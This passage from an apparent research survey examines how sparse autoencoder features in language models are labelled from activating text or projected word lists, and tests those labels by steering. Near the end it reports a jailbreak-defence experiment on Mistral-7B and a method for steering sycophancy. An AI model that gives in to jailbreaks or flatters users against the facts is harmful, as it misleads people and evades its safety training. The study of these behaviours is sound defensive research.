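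The usual remedy is to sample passages from the whole range of activation, for both labelling and scoring. Paulo and colleagues found that this raised the median fuzzing score from 0.73 to 0.77 and the median detection score from 0.72 to 0.74, although labels from top passages were better at ruling out inactive text. For one feature, the top passages led to a label about buffers, meaning things that separate or protect. Passages from the whole range also included "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy, and a label that covered these too raised the detection score from 0.74 to 0.93. The feature seems to respond partly to a string of letters, which was not apparent from its strongest examples.

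Wider sampling can also hide a real pattern. For another feature, the label based on the top passages was about food and leftovers, and its detection score was 0.89. The label based on passages from the whole range was a vague one about words near prepositions and articles, and it scored 0.54. In the medical example, a labeller who saw four passages from each tenth of the activations would find medical abbreviations in only about two of the 40, and would probably choose the label "capital letters".

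Which label is better depends on what it is for. Predicting whether the feature is active requires the broad label, but someone interested in the feature's largest contributions might prefer the narrow one. The 50 medical tokens are 5% of the activations but account for 57% of the total squared strength, the quantity that matters for reconstructing the model's activations. I think the objection therefore rules out treating a top-ranked label as a complete description, but not using it to describe the strongest activations.

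The same objection applies to word lists, and sampling passages doesn't fix it, because vocabulary projection doesn't measure how active a feature is. The nearest equivalent is to include words from further down the ranking. The direction promotes these words less strongly, but they may have little to do with the text on which the feature is weakly active.

### Text that fits but leaves the feature inactive

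Detection starts from passages on which a feature is known to be active or inactive. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) instead tests whether a feature activates on new texts about the same concept. It gives GPT-4.1-mini 15 short texts that activate the feature and has it write ten more like them. The feature's sensitivity is the fraction of the new texts that activate it.

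This nearly measures what detection with random passages misses. If a label described the example texts perfectly, the feature's sensitivity would be the label's precision on new text of the same kind. Tian and colleagues leave the label out of the prompt because otherwise either the label or the feature could cause a failure. In early trials, adding an automatic label to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the feature. After reading samples, they attributed this to labels that were sometimes too general or imprecise.

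Tian and colleagues ran their main test on an autoencoder with about a million features, trained on Gemma 2 2B. Most of the features they examined had high sensitivity. Of the 1,347 features with an automatic interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had 0.2 or less. They conclude that many interpretable features have poor sensitivity, but those 82 are only about 6% of the high-scoring features.

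The failures seem to come from the features, not from bad writing by GPT-4.1-mini. In a blind check, annotators compared 62 of the texts that had failed to activate a feature with texts that had succeeded. They rated 79% of the failures "indistinguishable" from the examples, compared with 83% of real activating texts. One known cause is feature absorption, in which a general feature can fail to activate because a more specific one activates instead.

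Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 in autoencoders with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million. Larger autoencoders therefore score better on detection but worse on sensitivity. These results are compatible because text that activates a narrow feature is easy to distinguish from random text, but the feature may activate on only some of the text that fits its apparent meaning.

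The true decline could be larger or smaller, because Tian and colleagues excluded features that were too rare or that stopped activating on shortened examples. This removed 51% of features from the 65,000-feature autoencoders and 79% from the largest ones, so the figures describe common features that don't need much context.

### Readable inputs and readable outputs

The words that activate a feature and the tokens it promotes can suggest different labels. *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes a Pythia-70M feature that is most active on words such as "north", "west", "east" and "southern". The tokens it promotes include "ward", "bound" and "ampton", which complete "northward", "westbound" and "Northampton", as well as "facing" and "coast". A labeller would write "compass directions" after seeing the activating words,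 but might write "word endings" or "places" after seeing only the promoted tokens.

Li and colleagues collected both kinds of words for 100 neurons and 100 sparse autoencoder features. To get the promoted tokens, they made the feature highly active and ran the rest of the model, so these lists also reflect the later layers. Three people rated how readable each kind of list was, from 1 to 5. The raters agreed fairly well, with rank correlations (Kendall's τ) between 0.72 and 0.81.

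The table shows the Spearman rank correlation between each of three automatic scores and the human ratings. The similarity scores are the average cosine similarity between embeddings of the words on a list.

| Automatic score | Ratings of activating words | Ratings of promoted tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0.67 | 0.12 |
| Similarity of activating words | 0.70 | 0.24 |
| Similarity of promoted tokens | 0.23 | 0.80 |

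A high simulation score is therefore a reasonable sign that a feature's inputs make sense, but almost no sign that its output word list does. The automatic scores for inputs and outputs also had a correlation of less than 0.15, so good detection or simulation scores can't be used to validate word lists. This evidence is from the middle of a very small model, though, and the two sides may agree more closely in other layers.

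Similarity scores are also cheap and repeatable. Simulation with GPT-4 cost about $1 per feature, and its results fell short of the usual standard for consistency when Li and colleagues ran it twice. But a similarity score can't show whether a label is right, and neither can an ordinary odd-word-out test.

Li and colleagues measured faithfulness separately from readability, as how much the model's output changes when they alter a direction. The two measures had a correlation of 0 to 0.3. Autoencoder features scored higher than neurons on both, but a feature with an excellent label may still have little effect on the model's output.

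### Predicting a classifier with word lists

*ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether explanations such as word lists help a language model predict what a text classifier will do. GPT-4o-mini read a description of the directions that mattered most for each class, usually saw 20 examples of the classifier's decisions, and then predicted its decisions on 20 new texts. The classifier got half of the texts wrong, so GPT-4o-mini could not succeed just by classifying them correctly.

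One kind of explanation was a list of the five words that most activated a direction, plus the five that activated it least if it had negative values. The other was a label proposed by OpenAI's o1 model, along with sentences to illustrate it. Each direction received the label whose sentences activated it most.

The word lists ranked first on all four datasets (occupations, two sets of film reviews, and emotions in tweets) and for four of the five classifiers. Replacing GPT-4o-mini with Gemini 1.5 Flash or Pro on a smaller set of tests gave the same ranking. On one set of film reviews, the o1 labels did worse than no explanation.

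*ConSim* also compared decompositions, this time with explanations that included word lists. When the explanation was only a word list, non-negative factorisation ranked first, followed by independent components, sparse autoencoders and unmodified neurons. Principal components and singular vectors ranked last, below giving no explanation at all. This agrees with the simulation evidence against principal components and is more relevant to word lists than that evidence, even though the task was to predict a classifier's output instead of a feature's activity.

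The rankings show which method won more often, but not by how much. Explanations also helped only when Poché and colleagues replaced class names such as "surgeon" with labels such as "Class_0". With real names, GPT-4o-mini seems to have relied on its training rather than the explanations. The word lists could also be hard to interpret. One consisted of "faith", "elizabeth", "henry", "kelly" and "london", which may have been useful clues even without a theme anyone could name.

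*ConSim* doesn't directly compare labels based on word lists with labels based on excerpts. It used word lists without labels, and o1 proposed labels without seeing passages that activated the directions. The lists also contained words that activate a direction, not words it promotes. The Mistral study compared both kinds of label, but its judge never checked them against new text. Work on output-centred descriptions comes closer to a direct comparison, although it focuses mainly on how a feature affects the output.

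A direct comparison could use the same features, labeller and unseen passages for both kinds of label. In ordinary detection, a judge decides whether a passage contains what the label describes. For a projected word list, the judge should also decide whether a word that fits the list is likely to come next. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words about reputation. Its detection score was only 0.6, because it is active wherever such a word is likely, and those contexts have no simple description. A word list might label this feature easily but still do badly on ordinary detection.

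### Labels generated from the direction

In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) try to generate excerpt-style labels from the direction alone. They add a feature's decoder direction to a language model's activations while the model reads a fixed prompt, and train the layers above that point so that the model writes the feature's label. The training labels come from Neuronpedia, a public collection of feature explanations that language models wrote from the text that most strongly activates each feature.

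The score is the share of new features whose generated label agrees with Neuronpedia's, according to a judge. The best version used Gemma 3 27B, directions from layer 16 and 48,000 training labels. It scored 56.1% on 1,000 features that had passed a strict quality filter, and 80.5% on 200 features from the part of the dictionary that the autoencoder's training prioritises. Smaller models scored lower, and the 1B model scored less than 7% on the strictly filtered features at its deepest layer.

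Meng and colleagues acknowledge that agreement doesn't show that a label is correct. They criticise excerpt explanations as superficial, but they train their model on such explanations and score it against them, so it can inherit the interpretability illusion. The filter also removed features whose examples lacked a clear pattern. Even so, 56% is far more than one would expect if a direction contained little information about when its feature is active. A word list shows only the part of that information that lies in how the direction lines up with the output embeddings.

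The method works best in earlier layers, the opposite of what one would expect from vocabulary projection. With 12,000 training labels, agreement for the 27B model on the strictly filtered features fell from 49.2% at layer 16 to 20.2% at layer 53, possibly because later directions have more to do with the next word than with the current text. But the model also has fewer layers left to turn a direction into a label when it is added at layer 53, so the drop may come from the method instead of the directions.

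## Does changing the direction do what the words say?

Vocabulary projection ranks words by how much their scores should rise when a model adds more of a direction to its activations. A label based on the top words is therefore a prediction about the model's output. Researchers can test this prediction by steering, which means amplifying or removing the direction and seeing how the text changes. If "medical abbreviations" is the right label, amplifying the direction should produce more of them, and removing it should produce fewer wherever the model would normally have used the direction.

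Adding the direction in the last layer must, by arithmetic, make the listed words more likely relative to the rest, apart from the effect of normalisation. Steering is more informative in earlier layers, because later layers may transform the added vector. Steering also tests the label, since arithmetic can't establish whether the listed words share the concept that the labeller named.

### Labels from passages and labels from output words

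Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues compared three kinds of evidence for labels in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*:

- Excerpts: the passages on which a feature is most active. Most of these labels came ready-made from Neuronpedia.
- Vocabulary projection: the 50 tokens with the highest scores and the 50 with the lowest.
- Token change: the 20 tokens at each end of a ranking by how much their scores change, on average, when the feature is held at a high value. The model reads 32 random prompts for this, so the list includes the effect of later layers.

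GPT-4o mini wrote the labels from the two kinds of word list. Each label then went through two tests. For the input test, Gemini 1.5 Pro read the label and wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The label passed if the feature's average activation was higher on the first five.

For the output test, the model continued three open-ended prompts, such as "I think", with the feature held at each of four strengths, producing 12 short texts. It did the same for each of two random features, and GPT-4o mini had to pick which of the three sets matched the label. Random guessing would be correct a third of the time.

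The table gives the percentage of labels that passed the input test, followed by the percentage that passed the output test. The 95% margins of error are between 1.3 and 2.8 points.

| Evidence for the label | Gemma 2 2B, residual stream features | Gemma 2 2B, feed-forward features | Llama 3.1 8B, residual stream features | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excerpts | 56.6 / 49.2 | 50.4 / 35.1 | 30.3 / 71.8 | 85.6 / 36.9 |
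| Vocabulary projection | 50.1 / 56.5 | 20.9 / 37.2 | 18.2 / 64.2 | 71.2 / 45.8 |
| Token change | 44.7 / 54.9 | 22.3 / 40.3 | 21.4 / 72.0 | 74.0 / 43.8 |
| Both word lists | 53.1 / 63.0 | 24.3 / 46.6 | 20.9 / 67.4 | 72.4 / 44.3 |
| All three, one label | 66.6 / 64.9 | 55.7 / 48.7 | 36.0 / 71.2 | 86.2 / 41.8 |
| All three, labels joined | 57.7 / 66.9 | 31.6 / 49.9 | 28.5 / 75.4 | 84.9 / 44.6 |

Of the three single methods, excerpts did best on the input test in every column. Gur-Arieh and colleagues write that the word-based methods did better on the output test for all models and feature types, but in their table, projection scored 7.6 points lower than excerpts on Llama's residual stream features. In the other columns it scored 7.3, 2.1 and 8.9 points higher, though the 2.1-point difference is within the margin of error. The biggest differences are all on the input test, where excerpts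 led projection by up to 29.5 points. Word lists do seem to describe a feature's effect on the output somewhat better than excerpts do, but the advantage depends on the model.

Many labels of every kind failed the output test. With the same correction for guessing as in the word intrusion test, projection's score of 56.5% implies that about 35% of its labels fit, and its score of 37.2% implies that only 6% do. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that feed-forward layers change the residual stream gradually, which may make their features harder to steer. If so, some labels for these features could be right even though they failed the test. Projection also did worse in early layers than in late ones, as expected.

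The input scores for neurons can't be compared with those for autoencoder features. If a sparse feature is inactive on all ten sentences, the two averages tie at zero and the label fails. A neuron's value is almost always non-zero, so even a useless label would pass about half the time.

### Combining the two

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried two ways of combining the evidence, giving the labeller all of it at once and joining the three finished labels. On Gemma's residual stream features, both approaches raised the output score by 8 to 10 points over the best single method. Giving the labeller everything at once also raised the input score by 10 points.

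No combination was best everywhere. On neurons, projection alone had the highest output score in the table. The highest input score for neurons, 89.8%, came from the research organisation Transluce's more elaborate excerpt method, which writes several labels and keeps the one with the best simulation score. Joining the labels often lowered the input score, most of all on Gemma's feed-forward features.

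The paper also argues that word lists can often replace excerpts while using much less compute, noting that the two lists together came within 3.5 points of excerpts on the input test. That figure is for Gemma's residual stream features. In the other three columns the gap was 26.1, 9.4 and 13.2 points, so word lists are usually a worse guide than excerpts to when a feature is active.

### When both labels are right

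Two labels for a feature can differ because the text that activates it differs from the tokens it promotes. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability Pipelines with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, a blog version of the paper, describes a Gemma feature that is most active on "Inauguration", "Election", "Race", "funeral" and "opening". Its top output tokens are "week", "weekend", "day", "month" and "year". The feature seems to respond to events and promote words that complete phrases such as "election year". A labeller who saw only the activating passages would write "political events", while one who saw only the top output tokens would write "units of time".

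Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared excerpt and word-list labels by hand for 100 Gemma features, using only labels that had passed both tests. The two labels were similar for 41% of the features. For 23% they described complementary aspects, as in the example above, and for another 23% the word-list label was a broader version of the excerpt label. For the remaining 13% the labels had no clear connection. Labels that work therefore often differ, and a difference doesn't mean that one of them is wrong.

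Word lists also helped find text that activates supposedly dead features. The researchers made about 1,600 prompts for each of 1,850 features that Neuronpedia classed as dead, using the feature's word lists and the labels based on them. The prompts activated 85 feed-forward features and 491 residual stream features. In 73% of these cases, the start-of-text marker followed by a single listed token was enough.

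This is relevant to the Mistral labelling experiment, in which 61% of features were never active on the validation text. Some of those features may still be useful. But with 1,600 attempts per feature, some successes might be unrelated to the chosen words. A control using words from other features' lists would show how many.

### Removing a feature and watching its top word

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* uses only the weights. It compares a feature's decoder direction with the output embeddings to find the tokens the feature promotes, and its encoder direction with the input embeddings to find the tokens the feature responds to. The paper calls a feature semantic if its top ten tokens have similar spellings and similar embeddings, and if its scores are concentrated on a few tokens.

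By this standard, about a quarter of the features in Gemma 2 2B and 9B have a coherent output list, averaged over layers. This figure is weak evidence of how many features are meaningful, because the paper set each of the three thresholds so that half of the features passed in one chosen layer. The share passing all three in that layer would be an eighth if the measures were unrelated and half if they were identical. Some of the lists are also only loosely "semantic". One consists of "Ex", "ex", "EX", "exh", "eks" and similar strings.

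The differences between layers are more informative, because the thresholds are the same for every layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, almost no features have coherent output lists in the first layers, while more than half do in the last. Coherent input lists become rarer in later layers, with almost none after the first third of the network. This casts some doubt on the Mistral word lists, which came from layer 8 of 32, although Mistral may differ from Llama.

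To test whether the output lists describe what the features do, the paper removed 100 semantic features per layer, one at a time, each on the prompt that activated it most strongly. It measured how much the score of the feature's top token changed. For comparison, it removed a non-semantic feature of matching size that was active at the same position. The semantic feature had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the model and layer. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1 for semantic features and between 0.02 and 0.13 for non-semantic ones. A change of 0.8 alters a token's odds against an unaffected token by a factor of about 2, and a change of 7.1 by a factor of about 1,200.

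Part of this result follows from how the paper chose the features. Removing a feature of strength z from the last layer lowers a word's score by about z(e · v), and the concentration threshold favours features for which this is large. The experiment also shows that later layers usually preserve the effect. It doesn't test any labels. The comparison also ignores the sign of the change, so a feature whose removal made its top word more likely would still count as a success.

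### Steering with a whole subspace

Steering can also work without revealing anything about individual directions. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy*, used principal components to control sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with users even when they are wrong. They made 200 pairs of prompts, each with one sycophantic and one honest prompt, and applied principal component analysis to the differences in activation. They kept the first 100 or 150 components, depending on the model.

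To steer, they split each activation into the part within these components and the remainder, then multiplied the first part by β² and the remainder by β. Raising β above 1 made three models more honest, and lowering it below 1 made them more sycophantic. Behaviour changed much more steadily with β than it did with four other methods, with an average rank correlation of 0.92 compared with −0.05. The largest shifts averaged 15.4% in each direction, compared with 8.7% for the other methods.

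This looks like good evidence that the components represent sycophancy, but it would not validate a word list for any one of them. The intervention depends only on the subspace the components span. Rotating them within that subspace would give every component a new word list and leave the steering unchanged.

The individual components may not be about sycophancy. Before the analysis, Chen and colleagues subtract the average difference between sycophantic and honest prompts, which the pairs share. The components describe how the pairs vary around that average, and since each pair uses its own exam question, some of this variation may reflect the subject of the question. Chen and colleagues are careful to describe the method by its observed effect and make no claim about the mechanism.

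### Defending Mistral against attacks

Wu and colleagues tried to make Mistral-7B-Instruct more resistant to jailbreaks, prompts that try to get round a model's safety training. They used word-list labels to choose which features to steer. GPT-4o-mini read the labels and picked out 141 features related to safety and 48 related to harm. The researchers then tried removing the harmful features, strengthening the safety features, and doing both.

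| Defence | Attack success | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.6% | 6.5 |
| Remove harmful features | 81.0% | 5.9 |
| Strengthen safety features | 73.2% | 6.0 |
| Both | 72.8% | 5.9 |
| Safety reminder in the prompt | 73.0% | 6.3 |

Steering reduced attack success by 8.8 points, to 72.8%, and lowered the helpfulness score by 0.6 points, to 5.9 (the figure in the paper's table; its text gives 6.0). A short reminder to respond responsibly reduced attack success to 73.0% and lowered helpfulness by only 0.2 points. All the attack rates are multiples of 0.2%, which suggests about 500 test prompts, so the difference in attack success between steering and the reminder would be a single prompt. Steering therefore showed no advantage over prompting. A much slower defence reduced attack success to 16.2%, with a helpfulness score of 5.3.

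When Wu and colleagues chose the safety features using excerpt labels instead of word lists, attack success was 83.0%, and with masked excerpts it was 80.6%. They conclude that broad labels about topics are more useful for steering than narrow ones about phrases. But some of the difference may come from the word lists covering the whole dictionary, while the excerpt methods could only choose among features that had been active on the validation text.

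We also can't easily tell which labels the experiment confirms. The method adds the average of the 141 safety directions, multiplied by a constant, to every token. That average could point in a useful direction even if many of the labels were wrong. The labels also imply a different effect from the one the experiment measured. For example, one of the chosen features had the words "contact", "phone", "location", "burning" and "smoke" on its list, and was labeled "Emergency response and location tracking". If that label is right, amplifying the feature should make the model write about emergencies, but the label gives no reason to expect the model to refuse harmful requests.

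Two further results make the role of the words doubtful. First, removing the features labelled as harmful had almost no effect on attacks. Wu and colleagues infer that awareness of safety matters more than forgetting harmful content, but the labels might be wrong, or other features might carry the same information. Second, strengthening the safety features worked only at layer 8. At layers 16 and 24, attack success was 83.6% and 82.6%, slightly higher than with no defence, although vocabulary projection should be more reliable there. Wu and colleagues attribute this to later interventions leaving the model less room to adjust its response. A comparison with the average of 141 random features would help show whether the labels matter at layer 8.

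### Steering compared with prompting

AxBench, a benchmark from 2025, is the standard comparison of steering methods. A language model rates each steered response from 0 to 2 on fluency, whether it follows the user's instruction, and whether it includes the intended concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. A response with ratings of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5, and a response that ignores the concept gets 0. AxBench found that simple baselines outperformed sparse autoencoders and that prompting worked best.

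Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that this result was partly due to poor labels. They labelled features in Gemma 2 9B with post tags from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, such as "baseball", giving each feature the tag that its activity predicted best. With these labels, steering came close to LoRA, the fine-tuning method that the benchmark uses as a reference, but prompting still did better.

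Jørgensen and Hansen's results come from a selected group of features. For each forum, they discarded features that scored poorly on an estimate of their effect on the output, then kept at most the 50 best matches between the remaining features and tags. They also chose a steering strength for each feature, whereas AxBench had used the same strength for all. When they steered with 100 random features and kept the Neuronpedia labels, the scores were largely consistent with the original benchmark. The selected features did better than random ones even when both kept their Neuronpedia labels, so better features account for some of the improvement.

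The tags describe when a feature is active, yet they often predicted its effect on the output. This held even without the filter for output effect, which surprised Jørgensen and Hansen. The Llama column in the earlier table also supports this, but the Gemma feature for events and time units is an exception. Other evidence is mixed. Jørgensen and Hansen cite a 2025 study in which more interpretable features tended to steer somewhat better, whereas Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite one that found a negative correlation between several input-based scores and a score based on intervention.

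Steering with autoencoder features has become a better way to control a model, but prompting still works better. Jørgensen and Hansen call this kind of steering "an exercise in controlled damage" and see it as mainly useful in research, where it can be used to test a label.

### Why successful steering doesn't prove a label

Jørgensen and Hansen say that successful steering would confirm a feature's "ground truth" label. This is too strong, because several labels can pass the same test. If amplifying a direction makes a model write about poodles and terriers, a judge will accept "dogs", "pets" or "animals", especially when the other texts to choose from come from two random features. A wrong label could pass too. All 15 words for the Vicuna direction labelled "Indonesian words" contain the letter u, which the label leaves out. Amplifying that direction might well produce Indonesian words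 such as "satu" and "baru", and a judge would then match the text to the wrong label.

Steering can also produce an effect that the model never produces by itself. For example, the output embedding of "doctor", labelled "doctors", would pass a steering test in the last layer even if the model never added anything along that direction. Amplifying a direction therefore doesn't show that the model relies on it. To test that, a researcher has to remove the direction from the model's activations on ordinary text where it is active.

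High steering strengths also make a direction look more specific than it is. If the top word scores 0.2 more than the second on a direction, adding the direction once multiplies the odds of the top word over the second by 1.2, and adding it ten times multiplies them by 7.4. So a direction that slightly favours a broad group of words can fill the text with the top few when a researcher amplifies it enough.

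Failed steering doesn't prove a label wrong either. Other features may compensate for the change, or the steering strength may be too low. Some features may also affect the model without promoting any words. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* points out that a feature can affect which earlier tokens the next attention layer draws on, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues note that word lists are poorly suited to features that represent a token's position.

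A more demanding test would compare rival labels directly. A researcher could amplify the Vicuna direction moderately and see whether Indonesian words without a "u" or words from other languages containing a "u" become more common. Repeating the test with random directions of the same length would show how large a rise to expect by chance.
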